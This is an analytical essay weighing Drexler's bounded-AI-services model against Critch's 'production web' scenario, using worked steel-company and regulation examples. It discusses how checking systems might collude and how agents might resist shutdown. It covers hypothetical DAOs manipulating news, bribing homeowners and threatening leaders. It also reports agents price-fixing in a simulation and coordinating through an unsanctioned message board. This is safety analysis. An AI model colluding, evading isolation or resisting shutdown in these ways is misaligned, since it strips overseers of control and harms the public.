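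Translation is Drexler's main example because it can draw on almost unlimited knowledge. To translate any book well, a system would need to know about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, and its developers would have good reasons to keep adding more. Google had already trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. But a translation system only turns one text into another, and then its task ends. Acquiring money or protecting itself wouldn't help it translate, however capable it became.

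The example shows that a system can have vast knowledge without vast ambitions. But it is a convenient example because a text has a definite end, unlike a business. Most of the work inside a company could be bounded in the same way, but a person or a system would still have to decide what to order next.

### Separate development and mutual checks

Drexler also separates the development of a system from its use. A translation program doesn't need the means to develop AI, and the released version can stay exactly as it was when engineers tested it. Improvements come from outside the system, so a self-driving car doesn't have to change itself on the road. Its maker can collect experience from a thousand cars, a thousand times as fast as from one, then train a new version, test it and send it to the whole fleet.

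The other safeguard is to have many systems check one another, with some proposing plans and others looking for faults. These systems might collude, which Drexler says is easier when they are few and similar, interact repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some don't take part. Designers can create the opposite conditions by using many different systems, giving critics the job of finding faults, and erasing each system's memory between tasks. A single critic that doesn't collude can then expose a bad plan.

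This depends on the critics making different mistakes. If each has a 50% chance of spotting a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of five will spot it 97% of the time. If all five are copies of one model and miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 50%.

Drexler designed these checks for systems that answer one client's questions. Rival companies differ in that they deal with each other repeatedly and can often see each other's prices. In a simulation, several of the AI agents that ran competing vending machines tried to fix prices.

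### Would competition force people to hand over strategy?

Critch's scenario begins with companies that give decisions to AI because those that hold back lose business. Drexler thinks this pressure is strong only for what he calls tactical decisions, where speed can determine who wins. Computers already react faster than people when they control vehicles, launch defensive missiles or trade shares, and an army or a trading firm that refused to use them might lose. Strategic decisions guide action over a long time, so their quality matters more than their speed.

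Drexler argues that people can get high-quality decisions without giving up control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. In an emergency, a leader could scan the suggested options and choose by instinct. A strategy that people chose slowly can also include fast responses. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but it allows for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, since handing over ever more important decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. In a later section on defence against dangerous AI agents, he likewise suggests that security systems could react quickly while people chose the strategy at a human pace.

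The difference in workload supports him. If the battery company placed two million orders a year and a person spent one minute approving each, it would need about 17 full-time staff to approve them. The board would spend 24 days a year on twelve strategic choices at two days each, so a rival that skipped that work would save little.

This assumes, though, that strategic choices stay rare. If the market changed so fast that the board had to reconsider its strategy every working day, the board would need about 500 days a year. Drexler thinks events that demand such fast changes would be rare, especially for people who already had superb advice. But his example of a long-term strategy comes from a government. A company's competitors would have superb advice too, and could use it to keep changing their prices, products and partners.

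He also makes an exception for senior people, who might lose their authority if others with more power stopped trusting them. A chief executive can be in this position, because the board can dismiss one who slows the company down. Richard Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after several conversations with Drexler, that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

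A chief executive who can't improve the strategy might still notice that it no longer serves the owners. Drexler's prediction relies on this, because he expects people to keep control as long as they aren't highly confident that AI shares their preferences. The prediction therefore weakens as AI appears more trustworthy, whether or not it deserves the trust.

Elsewhere in the report, Drexler argues that human oversight doesn't have to slow down basic research on AI methods, because people can set goals and watch for problems without making the research wait for them. He notes that applications that act on the world raise different concerns and leaves them out of that discussion, so it doesn't cover running a battery company.

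For such applications he argues instead that consulting people is part of doing the job well. An engineer who asks drivers what they want will design a better car, so the time isn't wasted. This gives companies a commercial reason to keep people involved as long as people are the customers. The reason is much weaker when one automated factory orders a part from another.

### Risks that remain without a single powerful agent

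Drexler writes that the services model "brings ample risks". The services could help criminals or make it easier to build a dangerous agent. They could also disrupt jobs, businesses, privacy and military security even when nobody intends harm, because a service to one person can threaten another. Drexler expects a particular problem with services that people enjoy even though they cause harm, such as addictive games. He thinks some of the questions this raises may have no solution, because the people affected welcome the product.

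He also warns that services which depend on each other could start to behave like an agent without anyone having designed one. He recommends studying when this could happen, and sees no sharp line between agents and other systems. People may also choose to build agents with open-ended goals, such as "money-maximizers", which he says present particularly difficult problems.

Drexler also explains how a whole economy could seek resources when none of its parts has that aim. Many AI safety researchers expect agents with very different long-term goals to pursue some of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler argues that bounded tasks don't create this incentive, but that a system of services can still show similar tendencies. He calls them tropisms, a term biologists use for tendencies such as a plant's growth towards light. The table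 lists the five he discusses.

| What an open-ended agent might seek | How the same tendency arises among services |
|---|---|
| **Its own survival** | People keep software that is useful and scrap software that isn't |
| **Unchanged goals** | Security services protect programs from tampering |
| **Greater intelligence** | Developers use AI to make better AI |
| **Better technology** | Competitors keep improving their hardware and software |
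| **More resources** | Services bring in money by being useful, or through theft and fraud |

Drexler points out that the world economy already does all of this. He thinks it would be a mistake to attribute these tendencies to a hidden mind, and the production web doesn't require one. A network of factories that expands to meet orders needs as much land as one that an agent planned.

Resource-seeking and other unlimited aims would get in the way of a bounded service, but he writes that such goals could naturally be "hotly pursued by human organizations (or AI agents) that employ AI services".

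### Why cheaper services could use more resources

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report in light of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. He thought his general picture still fitted well, although the technology had turned out very differently from what he expected. He also qualified his claim that optimisation limits systems. Developers do try to make models smaller and more efficient, but demand grows as services improve, so more copies run, use more resources and have more effects that nobody intended or expected.

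The translation example shows how large this effect could be. When computing costs $2 an hour, each contract takes five hours and costs $10. At 2 cents an hour, each takes 12 hours and costs 24 cents. If customers responded by ordering 100 million translations a year instead of one million, total computing would rise from 5 million hours to 1.2 billion. Every translation would still end on time and within its budget, but the industry would use 240 times as much computing.

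Drexler added that Darwinian pressures encourage agent-like tendencies, and that AI can evolve quickly. He didn't describe the mechanism in detail, but a company might, for example, try twenty versions of a sales program and keep the one that earns most. That version may be the one that follows up with customers and looks for new business, even if nobody asked it to. After several rounds, the company could have something close to an open-ended agent.

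He also conceded that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had thought. He expected people to develop them, even though services had made them less valuable. He worried most about people using AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.

The review skipped sections 26 to 37 of the report, including the one on competition and strategic decisions. Drexler said these were outside the review's focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise. The review therefore updated many of his other arguments but not the one about strategy.

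### Do general-purpose models undercut specialised services?

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a blog post written more than four years after the report, argues that the report missed the importance of foundation models. Developers train these large models on a broad range of material and then adapt them cheaply to particular tasks. In the post's hypothetical example, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, whereas a general model costs $999 billion once, plus $1 billion for each task.

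| Tasks automated | Separate system for each task | One general model, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| **10** | $10 trillion | About $1 trillion |
| **1,000** | $1,000 trillion | About $2 trillion |

Companies using separate systems would automate the most profitable tasks first and the rest slowly, but with a general model they could go from automating almost nothing to almost everything in a short time. Only a few companies could afford to train the best models, and most AI systems would be modified versions of them. A fault in one model could then spread through the economy, and critic systems built on that model might all miss the same flaw. But governments would find it easier to control a few developers than thousands.

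Some specialisation would survive because very general models cost more to run. The post suggests that a translation service could use a much smaller model, while an AI chief executive would benefit from being as general as possible. If so, companies would have the least reason to use a specialised model as chief executive, the job where an open-ended goal would do the most damage.

Readers disagreed about how much this weakens Drexler's model. In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one argued that AI was moving towards a single unified system, because all copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had the same memories and largely the same values. This reader thought OpenAI sold GPT-4 as a service for business reasons, not because of its nature. The post's author replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service because it didn't coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term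 goals. To keep AI systems bounded, another reader proposed splitting work into small tasks, erasing the model's working memory after each one, leaving final control to code written by people, and having models from different developers check each other.

The author has the stronger argument about limits. Foundation models weaken Drexler's forecast of how developers would produce services, but a model that can do almost anything can still be limited to one task, with a budget and a deadline.

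Ngo's deeper objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. When he wrote his comments, he had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. A service that coordinated all the others would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, so it might effectively be an agent. Even so, he finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single system that surpasses humans at nearly everything. If so, much of the economy could automate while services were still the main form of AI.

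### What would an owner rather buy?

Drexler sees little reason to build risky general agents, because services could do anything useful that such an agent could. But services act only on request, and an agent that finds its own opportunities saves its owner time. Suppose a shop earns $100,000 a year if the owner spends 500 hours choosing among plans that AI services suggest, and $90,000 if an agent runs it with ten hours of supervision. The shop earns more with services, but in the same 500 hours the owner could supervise 50 agent-run shops and earn $4.5 million.

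At a large company with a yearly profit of $10 billion, by contrast, careful human choices that raised profit by 1% would be worth $100 million, far more than the directors' time costs. Drexler's argument about strategy is therefore most convincing for a few very large companies whose boards make valuable decisions, and least convincing for thousands of small automated businesses, like the DAOs in Critch's story 1d, where an owner's attention is the scarcest resource.

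Drexler hasn't dealt with this objection at length. A summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists questions he leaves underexplored, including when people might still want agents and how economic power will become concentrated.

### How developers build agents now

Drexler believes AI has developed much as he expected. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent overview of his ideas, he writes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that products sold as "agentic" mostly organise work on particular tasks. He compares a safe arrangement to the way people run large projects. Under this arrangement, several AI systems propose competing plans, people choose one with help from AI advisers, specialised systems carry out parts of it within fixed budgets, and others monitor the results.

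Claude Fable 5.2's work on an operating system partly fits this description, because a person chose the project and the job had an end. But developers also give the same kind of model open-ended work, such as running the simulated business in Vending-Bench or the companies that NanoCorp advertises.

The difference between a service and an agent therefore often lies in the instructions, budget and permissions that somebody gives a general model. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models can readily take on the role of a system with goals, depending on the prompt. A company can now turn a bounded service into an open-ended agent by changing a few lines of text and giving it a bank account, so the limits are easy to adopt and to remove.

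In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler also expects AI to get around obstacles, sometimes by bypassing inflexible organisations entirely. This is in tension with his earlier confidence about strategy, because customers might bypass a company whose directors insisted on choosing every plan at their own pace.

He does offer a new reason for rivals to compete less fiercely. If AI could make the world a thousand times richer, securing that growth would matter more than gaining a bigger share of it. Suppose two powers each hold half of the world's resources, and each values every doubling of its resources equally. Peaceful growth would give each about ten doublings. Dominating the other and ending up with 90% of the total instead of 50% would add less than one more. If a failed attempt to dominate left a power with only what it has today, trying would make sense only if the chance of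 success were above 92%.

This is a strong argument against a government gambling everything on victory, but Drexler notes that it applies to a single large move, not to a series of small steps. Companies mostly compete in small steps, such as a slightly lower price or delivery a day sooner, and a company that keeps losing orders may close long before the economy has grown a thousandfold.

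## Which steps would bounded services block, and which would they leave?

Drexler's limits apply to individual AI systems, but the production web is a pattern among companies. If every company in Critch's story used only bounded services, the first three steps could go ahead almost unchanged. Steps 4 to 7 would become harder or depend on people's choices. Step 8 could still happen unless something limited the companies' total use of land and water. Neither Critch's post nor Drexler's report compares the two models step by step, so these conclusions are new analysis. They assume at first that companies keep to the limits.

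### Steps 1 to 3: a steel company with no agent

Imagine a steel company that has no managers, only five services.

| Service | What it delivers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast demand** | The tonnes of steel to make next week | After ten minutes of computing |
| **Request bids** | Offers from suppliers of ore, power and parts | When it has enough offers, or after a day |
| **Accept the best bid** | A signed contract | On signing |
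| **Schedule robots** | A work plan for the week | When the plan is complete |
| **Propose investments** | A list of projects with costs and returns | After a day, once a quarter |

A timer starts the forecast every Monday morning, and its result starts the next task. The company makes steel every week even though no service has a goal that outlasts its task.

Bounded services would leave step 1, in which firms hand management and engineering to AI, intact. Drexler points out that the tasks surrounding a service have natural ends too. Other services could consult users, choose and set up the right system, supply it with resources, monitor its quality and upgrade it, doing each job within a budget and a deadline. This conclusion assumes that managers' work divides into such tasks. Ngo doubted that the most demanding intellectual work does, but buying ore is much easier to divide up than writing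 a long critique.

Bounded services would also leave step 2 intact, because customers compare prices and delivery times, not software designs. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm's decision to automate depends on what it saves per task, so a service that saves as much as an agent leads to the same result. If services saved less, companies using them would fall behind companies using agents, which would create pressure to loosen the limits.

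Even without limits, automation doesn't always win customers. *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per café. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that ceramic cups, better seats and handwritten notes on cups had led more customers to stay. Companies that sell to people may therefore survive without automating fully, but a steel company that sells to an automated mine gains nothing from this kind of service.

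Step 3 needs only one sensible rule for choosing suppliers. Suppose the company plans to make 10,000 tonnes of steel, which takes about 16,000 tonnes of ore. An automated mine offers ore at $100 a tonne within 40 seconds. A mine with a human sales team would offer $98, but not until the next day, and a day's delay would cost the steel company $50,000 in late deliveries. The cheaper ore would save only $32,000, so the company buys from the automated mine. The mine with the human team would have to undercut the automated mine by more than $3 a tonne to win the order.

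The mine uses the same rule to buy robots, and the robot maker uses it to buy steel. The three companies begin to trade among themselves, although nobody has set up any service to prefer machines. A human purchasing manager could have followed the same rule with a spreadsheet. Bounded services would leave step 3 intact as long as delay costs buyers more than they could save by using slower suppliers.

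### Step 4: the choice that no rule makes

The fifth service ends by delivering a list. Suppose the company has $10 million in profit to spend this quarter, and the list has three entries.

- A second furnace would cost $10 million and earn $1 million a year.
- A bearing plant would cost $10 million, earn $1.1 million a year and replace the company's last outside supplier.
- A dividend would give the owners $10 million.

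A formula can rank the first two by profit, but it can't rank the dividend against them, because that depends on what the owners want the money for. A person must still make that choice. If nobody does, the money stays in the bank and the company makes about 10,000 tonnes a week until its furnace wears out. People also had to choose the rule for accepting bids, but only once, whereas they must decide what to do with new money every quarter.

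Whether step 4 happens therefore depends on who approves investment. Companies stop needing outside suppliers through purchases like the bearing plant, and stop needing human workers by buying the last few robots. If a person has to approve each purchase, that person can refuse. But the bearing plant is the most profitable project on the list, and a director who knows nothing about the mine's and the robot maker's plans has no obvious reason to turn it down.

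### What one standing order changes

Suppose the directors replace their quarterly meetings with a *standing order*, an instruction that stays in force until somebody cancels it. The order is to spend all profit on the most profitable project on the list. If every project earns 10% a year, the company grows by 10% a year. The table shows the company's size, measured in plants as large as the first one.

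| Years | If the owners take the profit | Under the standing order |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1 | 2.6 |
| **30** | 1 | 17 |
| **60** | 1 | 304 |
| **100** | 1 | About 13,800 |

The services are unchanged, and an inspector who examined them one at a time would still find that each has a task, a budget and a deadline. But the chain as a whole no longer has an end, because profit from the plants pays for more plants without anyone having to make a decision.

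A single company with this instruction would probably stop growing. Once its customers had enough steel, the forecast would stay flat and the list would run out of profitable furnaces. But if the mine and the robot maker gave the same instruction, each company's expansion would bring orders to the other two. The three could keep growing as long as they produced more steel, ore and robots than they used up.

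To find this problem, an inspector would have to follow the chain rather than test its parts. The inspector could note which task each result starts, then look for any path that leads back to its first task without passing a human decision, an expiry date or a cap, because such a path can repeat indefinitely.

The chain is still much less dangerous than an agent with a similar aim. Drexler imagines giving a system free access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on a fall in share prices, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The steel company's chain can't do this, because it only picks from a list of plants. That protection would disappear if somebody widened the fifth service's scope from steel plants to anything profitable, because the list could then include buying the local newspaper.

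*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) gives a reason to expect such orders to spread, because among machines that copy themselves, the version that multiplies fastest comes to dominate. Suppose two steel companies start with equal shares of a market and both earn 10% a year. If one reinvests all its earnings and the other reinvests half, the first will have 80% of their combined capacity after 30 years.

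Szentes also finds that an AI system is fully aligned only if the systems it helps to create are aligned as well. Similarly, a limit on a company has to cover the companies it founds. If the steel company caps its own growth but founds subsidiaries without a cap, the limit achieves nothing.

### Steps 5 and 6: easier to inspect and to switch off

Bounded services would weaken step 5, in which regulators lose track of what companies are doing. The objectives of Critch's companies lie in networks of parameters that an auditor can't read. A service may be just as hard to read, but Drexler argues that people can still control it by restricting the information and resources that reach it. An inspector could also test a service on its own, for instance by running the steel company's bid service on a thousand old auctions and checking whether it always picked the best offer.

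It is much harder to check what services do in combination. A company with 50 services has 1,225 pairs of them, and a thousand such companies have about 1.25 billion, counting pairs across companies. Most pairs never interact, but regulators would first have to find out which ones do.

The connections also tend to multiply. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* refers to Charles Perrow's work on "tightly coupled systems", whose parts depend on each other so closely that faults spread quickly. Critch adds that people often patch problems in such systems by coupling them even more tightly. After a late ore delivery, the steel company might connect its robot schedule directly to the mine's forecast. The next error in that forecast would idle the furnace, even though every service had stayed within its limits. Regulators would also have one more connection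 to follow.

Bounded services would also weaken step 6, in which people can no longer redirect or stop the companies. An open-ended agent has a reason to resist a shutdown, because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. The robot scheduler has no such reason, since its task ends every week anyway. A company could also let every authorisation lapse after 90 days unless a person renewed it, so that its board or the government could stop it by doing nothing.

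But people would depend on the steel just as much. A minister who let the authorisations lapse would cause the same shortages as one who ordered a shutdown, and anger the same voters. A security service with the bounded task of keeping intruders out of the factories each night might also keep out government inspectors, unless its instructions made an exception for anyone with a court order. Bounded services would therefore remove the machines' resistance to a shutdown, but people would still be reluctant to order one.

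### Steps 7 and 8: whose orders, and how much in total?

At step 7, the companies' output serves people less and less. A service works for whoever places the order, so whether bounded services block this step depends on who places the orders. If people choose the investments, the steel company's owners can stop building furnaces and have the steel made into houses. Under standing orders, the mine and the robot maker place most of the orders, which are filled whether or not any person wants the result.

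In his post, Critch quotes the research group AI Impacts on a businessman and a misaligned AI system: "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". That outcome requires both a careless Bob and an AI system with values of its own. With only a careless owner, the steel company can reach a similar outcome, in which no AI system gets the future but most of the steel still goes into plants for making more steel.

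Bounded services would not block step 8, in which resources run out, unless something also limited total use. Suppose a river can lose 60 million cubic metres of water a year without drying up, and 40 steel plants along it each have a permit to take one million. If the number of plants grows by 10% a year, there will be about 86 after eight years, and the river will dry up even though every plant has obeyed its permit.

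Drexler discusses a similar problem, taken from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which an AI agent told to cure cancer might fill the world with robotic laboratories at the expense of living things. He proposes dividing the research into many tasks for different systems, with strong human oversight of resource investments, experiments on living subjects and clinical treatment. The river example shows that dividing the work wouldn't be enough. Most of the protection comes from the people who decide whether to build the laboratories.

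### The eight verdicts

The table gives the verdicts for the slow version of the scenario.

| Step | Verdict | Mechanism | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Firms hand management and engineering to AI** | Intact | Services can do nearly all of the work | The work divides into tasks that end |
| **2. Firms that automate less fall behind** | Intact | Buyers compare price and speed | Services save about as much as agents |
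| **3. Automated firms trade mainly with each other** | Intact | A rule that penalises delay favours automated suppliers | Delay is expensive |
| **4. They no longer need outside input or human workers** | Depends on who approves investment | People can refuse the purchases that close the loop | They understand what the purchases add up to |
| **5. Regulators can no longer follow their dealings** | Weakened | Inspectors can test each service, but chains are hard to follow | Companies must hand over their records |
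| **6. People can no longer redirect or stop them** | Weakened | Services don't resist, but people still need the goods | No chain of services acts to protect itself |
| **7. Their output serves people less** | Depends on who places the orders | Owners can redirect output if they choose the investments | Owners want something other than growth |
| **8. Resources people need run out** | Intact without a limit on total use | Companies can obey their own limits while the total grows | Expansion remains profitable |

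Bounded services don't fully block any step. They help most in the middle of the story, where the danger comes partly from machines acting on their own initiative.

### Does the fast version lose more than the slow one?

In the fast version, DAOs act on their own initiative almost from the start. The next table covers the main events of story 1d.

| Event in story 1d | With bounded services |
|---|---|
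| DAOs introduce companies to each other for a commission | Could still happen |
| DAOs buy computing power to improve their own bargaining | Only if a person orders it |
| News sites leak stories that make companies readier to deal | Only if a person orders it |
| Other DAOs subsidise free houses to improve the public's view of DAOs | Only if a person agrees to pay |
| Homeowners receive gifts so that they won't demand regulation | Only if a person orders it |
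| Drones threaten heads of state | Only if a person orders it |
| DAOs fortify their territory in case of a future war with each other | Only if a person orders it |
| Factories build more factories | Could still happen under a standing order |

Six of the eight events require someone or something to have devised a plan to gain influence or survive a later conflict. Such a plan would serve no purpose for a service with a defined task and a deadline. Without these events, story 1d is close to the slow version. It has no scheming, coercion or fortified territory, and it no longer explains why people fail to resist in time.

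The slow version doesn't need any of the six, so the fast version does lose most, as long as people keep to the limits.

That condition is much harder to meet in the fast version, because anyone can use CoinMart's free software to launch a DAO. If there were 60 developers and each had a 99% chance of respecting the limits, there would be a 55% chance that they all did. If each had a 90% chance, that chance would be about 0.2%. A single DAO that discovers leaks and gifts might be enough, because the others copy whatever works.

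A person could also order the leaks or the drones on purpose, and bounded services would carry out those orders unless their designers had ruled them out. Limits would therefore help more in the fast version than in the slow one, but unknown developers in the fast version could easily ignore them. In the slow version, regulators would at least know which companies to inspect.

### Would directors keep the last choice?

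The verdicts on steps 4 and 7 depend on people continuing to choose investments. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority over strategy "unless forcibly dislodged". Critch expects boards to give it up gradually, because every meeting slows the company down. Both could be right about different decisions. A board might keep choosing which plants to invest in for years after it had stopped checking whether its software still did what the board wanted.

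The growth lost to delay helps show which of them is likely to be right about investment. A board that meets quarterly takes about 45 days, on average, to approve a new proposal. The table shows how much growth an investment misses during that wait, compared with a wait of two days.

| How fast investments grow | Missed in 45 days | Missed in two days |
|---|---|---|
| **10% a year** | 1.2% | 0.05% |
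| **Doubling every year** | 9% | 0.4% |
| **Doubling every four months** | 29% | 1.1% |

At today's rates of return, companies lose little by waiting for a quarterly board meeting, so few would gain much by abolishing it, which supports Drexler. If investments doubled every four months, the fastest rate in Binder's central estimate for a fully automated economy, companies with quarterly boards would fall far behind and Critch would probably be right. Even then, a company whose board could decide within two days would lose only about as much by waiting as a company with a quarterly board does now.

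The directors would also have to understand what they were approving in those two days, and AI systems would have written most of what they read. Drexler argues that an adviser rewarded for how events turn out can do better by steering the client towards a particular decision, while one rewarded for correctly predicting what would happen under each option gains nothing from persuasion. He warns that competition may still favour advisers whose messages are appealing. Directors who always picked the first item on a persuasive list would unknowingly have given a standing order.

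A company could test for this by deliberately making one in twenty proposals on the list clearly harmful to the owners. If the board rejected nearly all of these and still decided quickly, that would support Drexler. If it approved them about as often as the rest, its choices would be a formality. The test should also compare companies over time. If Critch is right, companies whose boards review carefully will lose business and then either shorten their reviews or close, whereas if Drexler is right, many will keep both their reviews and their customers.

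Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* also has people guide the work, but one reader wondered whether this would be fast or cheap enough for the jobs companies want AI to do. The figures above suggest that it could be fast and cheap enough for a handful of investments a year, but not for every order of ore.

### Would companies keep to the limits if breaking them paid?

Suppose a law requires a person to approve every large investment. The steel company could secretly use a standing order instead and earn an extra $2 million a year. The fine is $10 million, so breaking the law pays on average only if the chance of getting caught each year is below 20%.

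Suppose several competitors have already broken the law and are taking $4 million a year of the company's business. Breaking the law would win that back too, for a total gain of $6 million, so it would pay if the chance of getting caught was below 60%. Inspectors who catch 30% of offenders each year could therefore deter every company at first, but not after a few had cheated. To prevent this, they would have to act quickly against the first offenders or raise the fine to more than $20 million.

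Drexler says little about this problem. He names incentives to violate safety guidelines as a topic for further study. In his discussion of medical research, he suggests that if safety doesn't slow development much, unsafe development is best seen as a risk from bad actors. That fits a developer who releases a dangerous agent on purpose, but not directors who would rather obey the law and expect to lose their company if they do.

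The company could also obey the letter of the law by paying an employee to click "approve" on every proposal. Regulators would find a human approval at the right point in the chain, even though no human was actually making the decision.

Some limits may fail even when everyone means to keep them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board when they should have been working in isolation.

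Services may also act together without communicating. In an online discussion, Drexler conceded that copies of one system always "collude" in a trivial sense, because they give identical answers to identical questions. If ten steel companies used copies of the same investment service and gave it the same prices, all ten might decide to build a plant on the same river in the same week. This would be less likely if the companies used different systems.

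Secure software would help with isolation. Drexler notes that some practical operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security. But a proof covers only the software it describes, so it can't stop an employee from giving the investment service a bank password to save time.

### What would services need beside them?

Step 8 is the clearest case for a limit on total use. The river authority could issue only 60 permits, so the owner of a new plant would have to buy one from an existing holder. The limit would also have to cover subsidiaries, for the reason Szentes's model suggests. It would protect drinking water whether the plants belonged to people, bounded services or an open-ended agent, but an agent might lobby against it, hide its pumps or set up a front company. Bounded services would make the limit easier to enforce, because none of them would try to evade it unless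 a person asked.

Somebody would have to measure what every company used. Drexler discusses similar monitoring as a defence against dangerous AI agents, and suggests collecting enough information to put reliable upper bounds on what untrustworthy actors could physically do. He writes that crude security measures might require strict limits on everyone's resources, but better ones could be milder. Satellites and electricity meters can already reveal a lot about the size of a factory, so counting land, water and energy would require less inside knowledge than auditing a million contracts.

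Requiring human approval for investments would affect steps 4 and 7. Medicine has a precedent, since a hospital can't give patients an experimental drug just because a computer has ranked it first. But people couldn't review every investment. If a careful review takes two working days, one person can do about 110 a year. A company that doubled the number of its investments every year would need about 1,000 reviewers after ten years for every one it has now.

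The law could require human approval only for investments that replace an outside supplier, remove the last human workers from a process, or increase the total use of land or water. These decisions move companies towards steps 4 and 8. The steel company could buy a new conveyor belt without asking anyone, but it would need approval for the bearing plant. The approver would also need to see what the mine and the robot maker were planning. Otherwise, three people could each approve part of a closed loop without knowing that the loop existed.

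A company that accepted these delays alone would lose business, so competitors would need a common rule. If every buyer of ore had to keep its bids open for 24 hours, no steelmaker could deliver faster by deciding in 40 seconds, and all of them would order a day earlier. The mine with the human sales team would win the order at $98 a tonne. The rule would therefore weaken step 3, which bounded services leave intact. Companies that agreed on it privately might break antitrust law, so a government would probably have to make the rule or permit it. Foreign steelmakers would have to follow it too.

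Governments could also deliberately keep part of the supply chain outside the web. Discussing how widely AI development should spread, Drexler mentions that policymakers might prefer to divide complementary abilities among several organisations, so that they depend on each other and can see what the others are doing. The same idea could apply to bearings, chips or electricity. If a human-run public company were the only supplier of one essential part, the web couldn't complete its production loop without that company's consent. The part would cost more than one from an automated factory, so the steel company would keep asking for permission to make its own.

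Most of these measures would be easiest to introduce early. The 40 plants on the river use 40 million cubic metres of water a year, so at 10% annual growth a limit of 60 million wouldn't affect anyone for about four years. Until then, companies would have little reason to fight it, and nobody would depend on steel made with water above the limit.
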